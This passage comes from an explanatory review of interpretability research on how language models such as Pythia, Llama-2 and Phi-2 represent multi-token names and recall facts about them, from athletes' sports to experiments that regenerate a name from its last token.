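MLP layer 1 was also fairly unimportant. The table shows the probe's accuracy after each simplification, stopping at either layer 6 or layer 15.

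| What remains | After layer 6 | After layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, all components | about 90% | 98% |
| Bare name, no attention from layer 2 onwards | 85% | 94% |
| The same, without MLP layer 1 | 81% | 90% |

The researchers chose MLP layers 2 to 6 because adding more layers brought diminishing returns. They could have stopped almost anywhere between layers 4 and 15, and they believe the layers after 6 only strengthen an answer that is already there. But strengthening the leading answer would not change which sport scores highest, and in the bottom row errors fall from 19% to 10% between layers 6 and 15. The later layers may still be looking up the sport for roughly one athlete in ten, or they may be converting a sport that earlier layers found into the direction that L16H20 reads.

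For names of exactly two tokens, the researchers could simplify the first two layers as well. They fixed the attention weights at their average values, which had little further effect on accuracy. The input to layer 2 is then

first-name vector + surname vector + constant

The surname vector is the token's embedding plus the output of MLP layer 0, which acts as a second embedding. The first-name vector is what the attention heads copy from the previous position. Because the heads transform what they copy, "Duncan" has a different vector as a first name than as a surname, so the sum of the two vectors preserves the order of the names.

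This leaves a small model in which two tables supply the vectors, five MLP layers process the sum of those vectors, and L16H20's directions read out the sport. It was right for 86% of a filtered set of athletes with two-token names. In this model, attention combines the parts of the name without identifying the athlete, so the MLP layers have to both identify the athlete and supply the sport.

### Two ways to do the lookup

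The researchers tested two accounts of what happens inside those five layers. They stated both strongly enough that an experiment could refute them, and did not expect either to be exactly right.

Under the single-step detokenization hypothesis, each neuron both detects combinations of tokens and writes all the facts the model has stored about the people it responds to. A separate neuron for each full name would be wasteful, so each neuron covers several athletes. For example, a neuron that responds to Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would detect "Michael or Tim" followed by "Jordan or Duncan". It would also respond to Tim Jordan by mistake, and would write Duncan's facts whenever the text mentions Michael Jordan.

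Such errors can cancel out if each athlete activates a different set of neurons. Suppose 30 neurons respond to Jordan's name, and each also writes the facts of five other athletes. Jordan's shirt number then receives 30 contributions, while any other athlete's number usually receives only one or two. On this account, no layer depends on the output of another, so a single layer could in principle replace all five. The same neurons should also matter for every fact about a person.

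Hash-and-lookup instead has two stages. Some layers first turn the summed tokens into a key that is nearly perpendicular to every other name's key, even when the names share a token. Later neurons match these keys to facts. For example, a "baseball" neuron could have an input vector equal to the sum of all the baseball players' keys. Only the lookup stage would contain knowledge about the athletes.

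This second account is a precise version of the claim that early MLP layers build a lookup key. But in this account, the first seven layers both build the key and look up the sport, so even if it were right, the early MLP layers would do more than merge tokens.

### Evidence of an intermediate step

Google DeepMind's researchers cut the connections between the five layers, one pair of layers at a time, which should do no harm if each neuron works directly from the tokens. For example, they gave layer 4 the average output of layer 2 over all athletes instead of its output for the current athlete, while L16H20 still received the real output. Predictions became significantly worse, especially when they cut connections from layer 2.

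They regard this as only weak evidence of an intermediate step. Layer 2 might do something trivial, such as doubling the surname vector, and later layers might have adapted to the doubled vector during training. Replacing layer 2's output with an average would then disrupt those layers even though layer 2 had computed nothing useful.

A more elaborate experiment used the non-linear excess, which is zero for a sum and positive for an AND. A neuron can have a positive excess either because it computes the AND or because earlier layers have already done so. To tell these apart, the researchers compared the excess before and after the neuron's nonlinear function. The function in Pythia is a GELU, a smoother relative of the ReLU. Two made-up neurons show the difference, using a ReLU for simplicity:

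| Name | Neuron A, before | Neuron A, after | Neuron B, before | Neuron B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Smith | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keith Jordan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keith Smith | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-linear excess | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron A computes the AND itself, so its excess rises from 0 to 0.5. Neuron B has an excess of 1 from the start and only passes on an AND it has received.

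For each athlete, the researchers averaged over combinations of about 100 first names and 100 surnames. They multiplied the increase in each neuron's excess by the neuron's direct effect on L16H20, then added up the results. This sum is the part of the excess in the head's sport score that comes from neurons computing an AND and passing it straight to the head. If detokenization happened in a single step, this part should be nearly all of the total excess, but its median share was about 23%.

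Most of the effect therefore seems to pass through neurons that receive a combination an earlier neuron has already computed. The researchers consider this strong evidence against single-step detokenization, though they are wary of an experiment that takes "the difference of difference of differences". They made many subjective choices, such as counting a negative excess before the GELU as zero, but found similar results when they varied them.

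We can't tell from the 23% what the intermediate step contains. It could contain a key for Michael Jordan, as in the hash-and-lookup hypothesis, or a weak "basketball" signal. If layer 2 wrote that signal for Michael Jordan but not for Keith Jordan, a neuron in layer 4 that amplified it would also start with a positive excess.

### Nine facts about Michael Jordan

To test whether the same neurons matter for every fact about a person, researchers at Google DeepMind found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model knows: his sport, league, team, shirt number, college state, the year he entered the NBA, the year he played at the Olympics, the film he starred in (*Space Jam*) and the team he owned (the Charlotte Hornets).

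For each of the roughly 50,000 neurons in MLP layers 2 to 6, they replaced the activation at "Jordan" with the neuron's average over all 1,500 athletes, one neuron at a time. Each time, they recorded how the probability of the right answer changed for each of the nine facts.

The correlations between the effects on different facts were very low, except for a moderate one between the two years, 1984 and 1992, perhaps because some neurons affect years in general. Using another athlete's activation instead of the average gave similar results.

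This is evidence against the idea that single neurons write everything about Jordan at once. However, "basketball" and "NBA" were not even moderately correlated, though they are almost the same fact. One would expect more overlap between them if early neurons wrote broad attributes that several facts share. The researchers suggest that other neurons may compensate when one is missing, which would make the effects of single neurons hard to interpret. The experiment also covers just one athlete, who is much more famous than most of the others.

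### How the sport emerges over the layers

Hash-and-lookup predicts that a linear probe's accuracy on held-out names stays at chance until the lookup begins. The researchers trained probes on 80% of the athletes with two-token names and tested them on the other 20%, using ten random splits.

Accuracy was already about 50% for the summed tokens, before any of the five layers, presumably because some surnames belong to one famous athlete. It then rose fairly smoothly through the layers that were supposed to build keys, with a larger increase from layer 4 to layer 5. The pure hashing hypothesis is therefore wrong, though some layers may specialize in lookup more than others.

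These held-out probes are better evidence about enrichment than the 98% accuracy of the L16H20 probe. The model learned about all 1,500 athletes in training, so L16H20's "basketball" direction could be a sum of many separate keys, like the sum of the Paris landmarks. The held-out probes avoid this problem. Part of the rise could still come from better guessing, for example if the layers make a name's cultural origin easier to read, but the researchers doubt that such patterns come close to explaining the accuracy.

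Hashing should also treat familiar and invented names alike. The researchers paired every single-token first name in their data with every single-token surname, and compared the size of the MLP outputs for known athletes and for the other pairs. The outputs were larger for known athletes, even in MLP layer 1, which they had removed from the lookup without much loss. This surprised them, but a possible explanation is their other finding that layer 1 seems to help the later heads detect whether a name belongs to an athlete. That would also be enrichment, since being an athlete is an attribute.

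### What happens to invented names

The results are kinder to hash-and-lookup when it comes to breaking up sums. If an MLP layer's output were just a first-name part plus a surname part, the outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would have the same midpoint as those for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The researchers measured how far apart the two midpoints are:

broken linear structure = distance to the midpoint for the swapped names ÷ distance to the midpoint for two unrelated names

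Both distances start from the midpoint for the two real players. The ratio is 0 if the output is a sum, and close to 1 if Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan are no more like the real players than two arbitrary names.

The ratio was between 0.6 and 0.7 for most of the five MLP layers and slightly lower for layer 2. The states changed more slowly, from about 0.3 after layer 2 to 0.5 after layer 6, because each state still contains the original sum.

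Any nonlinear layer breaks up sums somewhat, so the researchers also shuffled the layers' weights at random, and the ratio fell to between 0.2 and 0.4. Training has evidently made these layers much better at separating names that share tokens. But adding facts about the athlete could have the same effect, because a layer that adds "basketball" for Michael Jordan and nothing for Michael Duncan also breaks up the sum.

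The better evidence for a key comes from a check in which the researchers started with pairs of unknown names instead of known ones. The result did not change significantly. The model has no facts to add about a made-up person, yet the layers' output for the name was still far from the sum of its parts. This is expected if the layers produce a key for any name, although the output might also contain guesses about the person.

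Together with the held-out probes, this suggests that the same layers separate names from each other, including names the model has learned nothing about, and add the sport for athletes whose sport it has learned. The researchers call this kind of mixture partial hash-and-lookup. They think their evidence broadly supports this hypothesis, but add that it is extremely hard to falsify.

### A neuron for baseball

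Most of the lookup is spread over many neurons, but the researchers found one in layer 5, L5N6045, that tends to be more active for baseball players than for other athletes. Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, the neuron is more active for the baseball player about 89% of the time.

The neuron also affects the answer by raising the score for baseball through L16H20 and lowering the score for football. When the researchers replaced its activation with an average, the model's loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284. The probability it gave the correct sport for a typical baseball player therefore fell from about 85% to 75%. That is a sizable effect for one neuron out of 50,000, but the model still gives baseball most of the probability without it.

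The neuron might retrieve the sport from a key, or it might just amplify a "baseball" signal from earlier layers. Its input and output vectors point in partly similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.46, so it does amplify something. The researchers then removed the neuron's output direction from its input, along with two directions through which L16H20 reads baseball. The neuron could still distinguish baseball players from others 83% of the time. It must therefore also use other information about the athletes, which could be their keys or a different representation of baseball.

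In news articles, the neuron tends to respond to baseball and sometimes to other sports such as cricket. On Wikipedia, it also responds to "External" in "External Links" and to "goal" in "goalkeeping". One reader suggested that the response to "goalkeeping" makes sense for a neuron that counts as evidence against American football, which has no goalkeepers.

The researchers ran one more test of whether the neuron uses individual keys, but later judged it uninformative. They took each athlete's state and removed everything that could be written as a combination of the other athletes' states, expecting the remainder to contain only what was unique to that athlete. The neuron still did better than chance on these remainders, at about 60% compared with 50%, which at first looked like evidence for a lookup from individual keys.

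This method is flawed because removing the other athletes' states doesn't remove everything the athletes share. Suppose there are only two baseball players, with states (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), where the first number stands for baseball and the others for the individual players. Removing the part of the second state that lies along the first leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1). Half of the shared baseball signal remains, so a neuron that only amplifies "baseball" would still respond. With 1,500 noisy states instead of two, the same can happen on a smaller scale.

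### The multi-token embedding

Nanda and colleagues conclude that early MLP layers act as a "multi-token embedding". These layers supply a vector for each familiar multi-token name, as an ordinary embedding table does for each token. They detect which of the most recent tokens belong together, such as the two in "Michael Jordan" or the three in "Queen Elizabeth II", and produce a vector from which later layers can linearly extract the person's attributes.

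This differs from a lookup key because facts can already be read from the vector. It also differs from a two-stage account, in which some layers merge the tokens and later ones enrich the result, because the researchers could not find a clean boundary between the stages. They call the process detokenization, but they use the word to include retrieving the facts. Someone who cites this study as evidence that early MLP layers "detokenize" names may therefore not mean that the layers only merge tokens.

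The evidence for the multi-token embedding is much stronger for sport than for other attributes. Nanda and colleagues read only the sport from the athletes' states. Their experiment with nine facts showed which neurons affect the other answers, but not whether those answers were linearly readable at "Jordan" by layer 6. The researchers acknowledge that they are extrapolating from one type of fact, though they think earlier research broadly supports them. They expect the account to apply when a model recognizes an entity and recalls something about it, but perhaps not when a question takes several steps.

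They also did not test whether the vector depends on the name or represents the person. They guess that when two people share a name, the model either ignores the less famous one or retrieves a mixture of facts about both, which it later separates using the context.

### Why there may be nothing more to find

The researchers spent six to seven person-months on the project before giving up on a full explanation. They suspect the mechanism may have no further structure that a person could understand.

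Their argument starts from the difference between memorizing and generalizing. A model that adds numbers can use a general method, and researchers can look for that method's intermediate results in its states. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball does not help to work out that George Brett plays baseball. The model has to store each fact separately, so training does not push it to develop meaningful intermediate steps. Researchers should therefore expect to find only two things between the name and the sport: features of the name, such as "the first name is George", and an incomplete version of the answer. The smooth rise in probe accuracy fits an incomplete answer, because the state after each layer contains part of what the five layers will eventually write.

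Describing any set of MLP layers as a table with an entry for each possible name is correct but trivial. A neat implementation, such as one neuron per athlete, would be easy to understand, but nothing in training favors it. The researchers also trained small models to memorize random labels for pairs of integers. These models were no easier to interpret, even though the researchers knew everything the models had learned.

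The argument is plausible, but the failure is weak evidence for it. As the researchers point out, they had 1,500 facts with which to explain about 50,000 neurons, and those neurons also store many other facts. They also tested quite specific hypotheses, and there are many others. A key that looks random would not count as a meaningful intermediate step in their sense, so the layers could still build keys even if there were no meaningful steps.

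Sparse autoencoders, which break a state down into many rarely active features, might find a feature for "is Michael Jordan". Nanda and colleagues had not tried them, and doubted that they would explain how the weights produce such a feature. A reader proposed retraining only MLP layers 2 to 6 to give one athlete a different sport, then checking which weights change. Nanda replied that this could not show whether the retraining had changed the stored fact or added a new one that cancels it, a problem he also sees in ROME.

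In a later review of the project, Nanda called the results "fairly negative" and recommended other approaches to interpretability. He still considers the project one of the studies of factual recall he trusts most, though he admits he is biased.

### Do early layers process only nearby text?

If early layers mainly combine tokens into names and words, they should depend only on the last few tokens. In their study of athletes, Google DeepMind's researchers noticed that changing "Michael Jordan" to "Mr Michael Jordan" made little difference to the state at the end of the name. They therefore tested a stronger claim, that the first 10–20% of layers specialize in nearby text for all tokens, not just those in names.

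They took passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, and recorded the state at a given token. Then they removed all the earlier text except the few tokens just before it and ran the model again. They compared the two states by cosine similarity, after subtracting the average state so that features common to all tokens would not inflate the result. If a layer depends only on nearby text, the similarity should be close to 1.

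Similarity was higher in early layers, but still not close to 1. With ten tokens of context, it was above 0.9 after layer 0 but often below 0.95. Squaring these numbers gives a rough estimate of how much of the state the cut left unchanged, about 80–90%. After layer 0, similarity declined gradually until around layer 10, then changed less.

Early layers use nearby tokens heavily. Even after layer 0, keeping just the current token gave a much lower similarity than keeping five tokens, so early states are not similar only because the layers have not yet changed the embedding much.

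Similarity also depended on the type of token. It was extremely high for word fragments, lower for common words such as "and", and lowest for commas, full stops and line breaks. The researchers suggest that the model has to assemble a fragment into a word before it can do much else with it. The meaning of a comma or a common word is usually clear already, so the model can start bringing in more distant text immediately. Their claim is therefore more convincing for the ends of names than for text in general.

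A reader argued that the results do not show specialization. The similarity falls mainly in the early layers, even with ten tokens of context. A fall means that a layer has brought in text from further away, so most of the long-range information seems to enter in those layers. The curves for five and ten tokens also fall in the same places, so layers don't seem to specialize in different distances. The reader suggested measuring directly how far back each attention head attends.

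The researchers replied that five and ten tokens are both short distances. Their claim was that early layers do not attend to text 100 tokens back, and parallel curves are compatible with that. But they had not published results for longer contexts, and the reader is right that a steep fall between layers 0 and 10 is odd evidence that early layers do not attend to distant text. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark later measured something closer to what the reader wanted and found that early layers do give more of their attention to the previous five tokens.

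Even if early MLP layers specialized perfectly in nearby text, that would not show what they do with a name. Merging "Michael" and "Jordan" and recalling that Jordan plays basketball both require only those two tokens.

### Retests and later models

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how well the circuit works by itself. They kept its connections and replaced the values on all the model's other connections. Accuracy depended heavily on the replacement values. It fell to 0% with values from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, far below the accuracy with average values.

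An accuracy of 0% is worse than guessing because the replaced connections carry a particular wrong answer. If the circuit recalls football for Phil Simms while the rest of the model processes baseball for Babe Ruth, the model answers baseball. Average values favour no sport, so even a weak signal from the circuit can decide the answer. The accuracies of 81–98% in the original study therefore show that the sport is readable at the name, but not that this route dominates the model's answer.

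Miller and colleagues do not think their result refutes the original study, which aimed to find where the model recalls the sport, not every component that affects the answer. Their accompanying post, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, adds that destroying the circuit and keeping everything else ruins performance with either type of replacement. This supports the original location only broadly. The circuit, as defined in AutoCircuit's *Sports players official* code, uses three-token names and includes the MLP layers up to layer 15, so the retest doesn't single out layers 2 to 6.

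Later research has also made the idea of an MLP layer as a lookup table more concrete. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, show how to write down the weights of an MLP that stores a given list of facts, without any training. A simple Hebbian memory adds up the products of keys and values:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

If the keys have length one and are perpendicular, multiplying W by k₁ returns exactly v₁. If they overlap, the result also includes some of the other values. This is one reason a model would benefit from separating the keys for Michael Jordan and Michael Duncan before looking anything up.

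*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) shows that such a memory can be replaced with little disruption to the transformer. After training a transformer with an MLP that stored who wrote which books, the researchers swapped in another that stored different authors. The loss on the other words in the sentences rose by only about 3%.

These models are relevant to the claim that there may be no further structure to find. A lookup table can follow a simple overall rule even if none of its neurons means anything individually, so researchers might discover the rule without explaining each neuron. But nobody has shown that Pythia's layers follow this rule, and Pythia uses five interdependent layers rather than a single memory.

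MLP layers can also take part in recall without storing the facts. Ravfogel and colleagues studied small models whose embeddings already contained the attributes, and the MLP selected the requested one. When they changed one attribute in the model's hidden state, the MLP gave the new answer to questions about that attribute, and its answers about the other attributes stayed the same. Layers 2 to 6 in Pythia can't be selecting a requested attribute, because they retrieve the sport from a bare name, with no question.

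Venhoff and colleagues later found that early MLP layers also contribute to recall in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B when the subject appears in a picture rather than as a written name, but not in the LLaVA models. This supports the view that early layers do more than merge a name's tokens. However, the models also receive a picture as many separate pieces, and the early layers may be needed to combine them.

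## What can be decoded from a name's last token

Google DeepMind's researchers decoded one fact, an athlete's sport, from the last token of the athlete's name. Other researchers have asked how much of the name itself can be decoded from that token. If the state at "nea" contains a lookup key for "Pietro Mennea", it should identify the whole name, but the individual tokens need not be easy to decode from it.

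### The pieces of a name fade

Feucht and colleagues started from the idea that the state at a name's last token might encode the tokens before it, so that a probe could read "Star" from the state at "Wars". They trained linear probes to predict nearby tokens from the states of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, with separate probes at each layer for the current token, the next one and each of the three before. The training data were 428,000 tokens of ordinary text.

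Feucht and colleagues tested the probes on facts that the models completed correctly, 5,063 for Llama-2-7B and 5,495 for Llama-3-8B. At the last subject token, accuracy fell sharply in the early layers for both the preceding tokens and the current one. The researchers, who had expected the opposite, place the fall at around layer 10 of 32. Names in Wikipedia articles and ordinary multi-token words, such as "intermittent", showed the same pattern. At the first and middle tokens of a name, the drop was weak or absent.

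At the end of a one-token subject, a probe could still identify the previous token nearly 100% of the time, more often than at tokens outside any subject. In "the capital of France", that previous token is "of", which isn't part of the name. In names of two or three tokens, the previous token is part of the name, and it became harder to decode. The model therefore seems to drop the tokens it has merged and keep the others. Some of the contrast may come from the prompts, since the word before a name is often a common one that a probe can easily guess. Probing for the current token would tell us more about one-token names. If "France" became harder to decode at its own position, the early layers would be replacing a token that needs no merging.

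Feucht and colleagues doubt that accuracy dropped at the last token of names because the probes' training text contained too few names. If that were the cause, accuracy would also have dropped at the first and middle tokens. They also found that subjects and other test sequences occurred at similar rates in the training text.

They call the effect erasure, but the result doesn't justify so strong a word. The probes were trained on tokens of all kinds, so they read a token from the directions the model usually uses to represent it. At the end of a name, the model may represent the same token in another direction, or in a way that no linear probe can read. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which probes states for the spelling of words, gives the same warning about its own results.

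The fading is consistent with both a lookup key, which does not need to keep the name's individual tokens decodable, and enrichment, since added facts could displace information about those tokens. Feucht and colleagues note that the fading happens at roughly the same depth as the enrichment Geva and colleagues described, but these probes would give the same results if the tokens were being merged at that depth.

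### Using the fading to find a model's words

Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into a score for how far a model treats a sequence of tokens as one unit. For each token in the sequence, they take the probes for the two tokens before it. They also take the probe for the sequence's last token itself. For each probe they compute

drop = probability of the right token at layer 1 − probability of the right token at layer 9

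A sequence of n tokens then gets the score

score = (drops for tokens inside the sequence − drops for tokens before it) / (2n + 1)

The subtraction penalizes sequences that start too late. Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits "Calgary" into "Cal", "g" and "ary". If "Cal" fades along with "g", the sequence "g", "ary" gets a lower score, because the real unit must start earlier.

High scores reflect more than fading. For a two-token word, only two of the five drops concern tokens inside it, so if both faded completely, the score would be 2/5, or 0.4. The two-token word "storm" scored 0.716 in Llama-2-7B, so by this formula the tokens before "storm" must have become easier to read between layers 1 and 9.

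Feucht and colleagues listed a model's implicit vocabulary by dividing 500 Wikipedia articles into non-overlapping sequences, choosing the highest-scoring sequences first, and keeping the multi-token sequences that occurred more than once. They found about 1,800 for Llama-2-7B, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. Many of the rest were fragments or came close to a real word or name. In an article about a swimmer, the top sequence was "Australian Institute", although the text has "Australian Institute of Sport". For Llama-3-8B, only 5% were words or names, and the list included phrases such as "by per capita income".

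The method also missed more than 98% of the multi-token words and names in the articles. So although the average effect is clear, we can't use the score to tell whether a model treats a particular name as a unit. Comparing famous names with invented ones would be useful, since a hash would merge both. Feucht and colleagues suggest studying such cases but analyzed only known entities.

### Reading a word back through another prompt

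A probe can only output answers that its designers fixed in advance. *Patchscopes* (2024) describes using the language model itself as a more flexible decoder. Researchers patch a state from one run into a different prompt, replacing one of that prompt's own states, so that the model generates text expressing the patched state's content.

Kaplan and colleagues used this method to test whether a model can read a split word back from a single state. For "unhappiness", which consists of "un", "h" and "appiness", the steps are as follows:

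1. Run the model on a text containing the word and save the state at "appiness" in some layer.
2. Run the model on the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", with the saved state in place of the embedding of X.
3. Check whether the model writes "unhappiness".

The second run never receives "un" or "h", so the model has to recover them from the saved state or guess them.

Kaplan and colleagues also artificially split words that Llama-2-7B normally receives as one token, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They compared the state at the last piece with the embeddings of all 32,000 tokens, without a second prompt, and counted a success if the closest embedding was the original word's. In a third test, they split words with typing errors.

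| Words given to Llama-2-7B | Success in the best layers | Success in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Words that always have several tokens | 64% (layers 5–7) | 77.4% |
| One-token words, split artificially | over 80% (layer 15) | 93.2% |
| One-token words with a typing error | about 40% (around layer 15) | 66% |

The first row is the most relevant to names. The model could use a state from layer 5 as if it were a word's embedding, although it had never received such a vector as input during training. This counts against the idea that only certain later layers can use the merged state, and it fits the "multi-token embedding" that Nanda and colleagues proposed.

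Getting the model to repeat a word does not show whether the patched state contains facts, because repetition requires only the word's identity, which a key would supply. Asking for a fact would not show this either. In *Patchscopes*, the prompt "The largest city in X" got better results than probes did, but the model runs all its layers on the patched state, so it can identify the country from a key and then look up the city itself.

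The artificial splits leave the same question open. If the state for a split "France" comes to resemble the embedding of "France", the model has recognized the word. That embedding may already contain facts about the country or may only identify it.

Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the 22.6% of words the model never repeated may be missing from its inner lexicon. Some of them may instead be in the lexicon in a form that doesn't work as input, since the state came from a later layer.

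The state at a word's last token also differs between real and invented words. Kaplan and colleagues made 10,000 nonwords by shuffling the tokens of real words, while keeping first tokens first and last tokens last. They classified the state at the last token of each test item by the labels of its four nearest neighbours among the training items. Accuracy was near chance in the first layers, rose between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% in layer 13. It reached only 61% at the second-to-last token, so the result depends on the word being complete. Most of the real words that were misclassified as nonwords were rare or complex, such as "Unitarianism".

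If the layers acted as a pure hash, giving every string an unrelated random key, the nearest neighbours of a new word would be a random mix of words and nonwords, and accuracy would stay near 50%. The states must therefore share something that marks a word as familiar, though this is much less information than a fact about what the word means.

### The work of attention and MLP layers

To find out when attention gathers a word's tokens, Kaplan and colleagues measured how strongly the second token of 5,571 two-token words attends to the first. As a control, they measured how strongly one-token words attend to the token before them. In layers 1 and 2 of Llama-2-7B, the two-token words attended more to the previous token than the one-token words did, but from layer 3 to layer 17 they attended less. Apparently the model gathers the tokens right away and then makes little use of their original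 positions.

Kaplan and colleagues compared each MLP layer's output with the embeddings, as they had done with whole states. In the test with typing errors, at least one MLP output matched the intended word in 70% of cases, usually a few layers before the state itself did. They concluded that the MLP layers retrieve the word and add it to the state.

They then removed the matching MLP outputs for words split into pieces, such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing". This affected only about 5% of the layers for each word, but the share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs made almost no difference. The test is somewhat circular, because they chose the outputs that most resembled the word and then measured whether the state still resembled it.

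A second version avoids this problem by measuring recall. The model had to complete "The capital of [country] is" for country names that are normally one token but were split into two.

| Condition | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Name left whole | 95% |
| Name split | 88% |
| Name split, random MLP outputs removed | 74% |
| Name split, outputs that match the country removed | 41% |

This is good evidence that recall depends on a few MLP outputs that restore the country's name. But an output that resembles "France" may also contain "Paris", so the experiment doesn't show whether these outputs provide only a lookup key or also facts about the country. A useful further test would be to remove the same layers' outputs when the name isn't split. If recall fell just as much, those layers would be doing more than repairing the split.

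Removing random outputs lowered recall from 88% to 74% in this experiment, but it hardly affected whether the word was recoverable in the first. Some MLP layers may therefore contribute to recall without helping to merge the name, as Kaplan and colleagues suggest, though the two experiments used different words.

Busigin and Pinter studied the separate roles of attention and MLP layers. They also split one-token words, and measured success by how similar a late-layer state at the last piece was to the state for the unsplit word. In Llama-2-7B, "po" plus "or" had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with "poor", but "err" plus "or" had only 0.48 with "error". They copied the attention output of layer 1 from successful words into failed ones that ended in the same token, which closed 53% of the gap to the successful word on average. For pairs that share their first token, such as "folder" and "food",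 copying the attention output closed only 1%, but copying the MLP output of layer 1 closed 53%. Attention evidently brings in the earlier piece, and the MLP layer combines it with the last one.

Busigin and Pinter disagree with Kaplan and colleagues about how the MLP layer does this. When they gradually scaled up its output from zero, the similarity to the whole word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95 at the normal strength. They argue that this rules out retrieval of a discrete entry. But they scaled the output after the layer had computed it, so even a vector retrieved in a single step would have had a gradual effect. Varying the layer's input would be a better test. The disagreement may also be small, because Kaplan and colleagues have in mind a "soft" lexicon, in which several vectors combine to form a word.

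The depth at which tokens merge matters more for factual recall. In Llama-2-7B, the state was 80% of the way to the successful word by layer 2 for two-token splits, and by layer 6 for six-token splits. If names behave similarly, MLP layers well beyond layer 6 must contribute to recall in some way other than merging. This is less clear in models that learn a vector for each position in the text, as GPT-2 does. In those models, merging takes 5 to 10 layers even for two tokens, and the MLP outputs that matter most for it are near the middle of the model, so merging could overlap with the early site that Meng and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL.

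Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that their method excludes most proper names. "Pietro Mennea", for example, has no single token to compare the result with.

### Regenerating a name

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested names of people, places and organizations from news articles. About 87% of the names had more than one token, and the median was three. As in the experiment with "unhappiness", they fed the state at a name's last token back into the model's input. They prompted the model to write out the name with a trained vector instead of an instruction in words. They trained one vector for each layer and left the model unchanged. Each layer's vector has to work for every name, so it can't store the names.

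They ran each test in two ways, giving the model either the state and the trained vector alone or both of these plus the original text, including the name. The table shows how often Phi-2, which has 32 layers, reproduced the exact sequence.

| What Phi-2 received | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| State at the last token of a name, layer 20 | 64% | 93% |
| State at the last token of a random three-token sequence, best layer | 9% | 19% |

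Morand and colleagues conclude that a model does not generally store a whole name in the state at its last token. When the text is available, the state only has to indicate which name is meant, and attention can copy the tokens from their original positions. The 93% therefore measures how well the model can find and copy a name, while the 64% comes closer to measuring what the state contains.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) supports this explanation. It finds that some attention heads copy text token by token and others copy the meaning of whole words. With 32 of the token-copying heads disabled, several models paraphrased passages instead of repeating them. The two kinds of head were easier to distinguish on words of two or three tokens than on one-token words. Since the token-copying heads can copy a name's spelling from its individual tokens, a model with both routes would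 gain little by also keeping the spelling at the last token.

Morand and colleagues found that the model could write out common names from their last token almost as if they were in its vocabulary, but often failed on rare ones. A name's frequency in typical training text mattered more than its number of tokens. Lack of room does not explain the failures, because adjusting random noise could make the model produce almost any chosen name of reasonable length.

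Even the 64% overstates what merging contributes. When Phi-2 received only the last token's embedding, before any layer had run, it still reproduced 33% of the names. Some of these names were a single token, and for the rest it must have guessed the earlier tokens from the last one. Given the average of the embeddings of all the name's tokens, it reproduced 51%, although it sometimes got the order wrong and wrote "YALIT" for "ITALY". The layers improve on this plain average by only 13 percentage points.

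The errors give a better idea of what the state contains. In a random sample from layer 15, Phi-2 wrote "Lee Dong-kook" for "Kim Pan Keun", another South Korean footballer, and "Bjorn Dæhlie" for "Ole Einar Bjorndalen", another Norwegian skier. It also changed "Guenther Huber" to "Peter Huber". In the first two cases, Phi-2 got the nationality and type of sport right but named the wrong person. A pure lookup key should identify the person without showing any attributes. However, the states came from news articles, so attention may have supplied the sport from elsewhere in the text, and the last piece of the name may suggest the nationality.

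(The count of exact matches is also strict. It treats "New York City" as an error if the article had "NYC".)

Morand and colleagues tested for facts by training a linear map on 50 landmarks to turn the state for a landmark into the state for its country. When they applied the map to other landmarks, the model produced the right country for 74% of them. A map trained on pure keys should fail on new landmarks, as a probe would on held-out names and for the same reason, so the states must share some information about countries. Some of this could come from the language of the landmark's name. Averaging the states of all the tokens in a name made the name easier to reproduce but the country harder to obtain, so the last token seems to be a better place to find facts about a landmark than to find its full name.

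### Names compared with random sequences

The model reproduced 9% of random sequences, compared with about 64% of names, which bears on the hash-and-lookup hypothesis. Morand and colleagues took the random sequences from the same news articles as the names and trained new vectors for them, so the model had the same chance to learn the task. If the early layers merged all strings in the same way, and the model could read the result, it should have reproduced random sequences about as well as names.

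This gap is evidence against a hash that treats all strings alike, but weaker evidence than its size suggests. The model itself does the decoding, and because it has seen many of the names before, it can complete them from partial information, which it can't do for three arbitrary tokens. A hash is also hard to reverse by design, so a model could give every string its own key and still be able to spell out only the familiar ones.

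The low score with the text present, at most 19%, is harder to explain this way, because the model only had to find the last token and copy it with the two before it. Names have clear boundaries, often marked by capital letters, while the model can find the start of a random sequence only by counting back. Morand and colleagues take the result as evidence that models have special mechanisms for names and perhaps for other meaningful units. A fairer control would use invented names with normal capitals, which have clear boundaries but no facts to retrieve.

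Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a last-token state almost surely identifies its input, though they left finding an efficient way to recover the text from that state alone to future work. A failure to reproduce a sequence therefore doesn't show that the state has lost it. The 36% of names that Phi-2 failed to reproduce from layer 20 may still have usable keys there, which later layers could use to look up facts even if the model can't turn them back into names.

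## Single neurons tied to single entities in Qwen2.5-7B

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona et al., April 2026) reports that a single early neuron in Qwen2.5-7B can often determine which entity the model recalls facts about. Yona and colleagues argue that these neurons represent the entity rather than its name. The title alludes to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025) describes similar cells in real brains, once known as "Jennifer Aniston cells", that respond to specific people, objects or ideas.

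### Finding a neuron for each name

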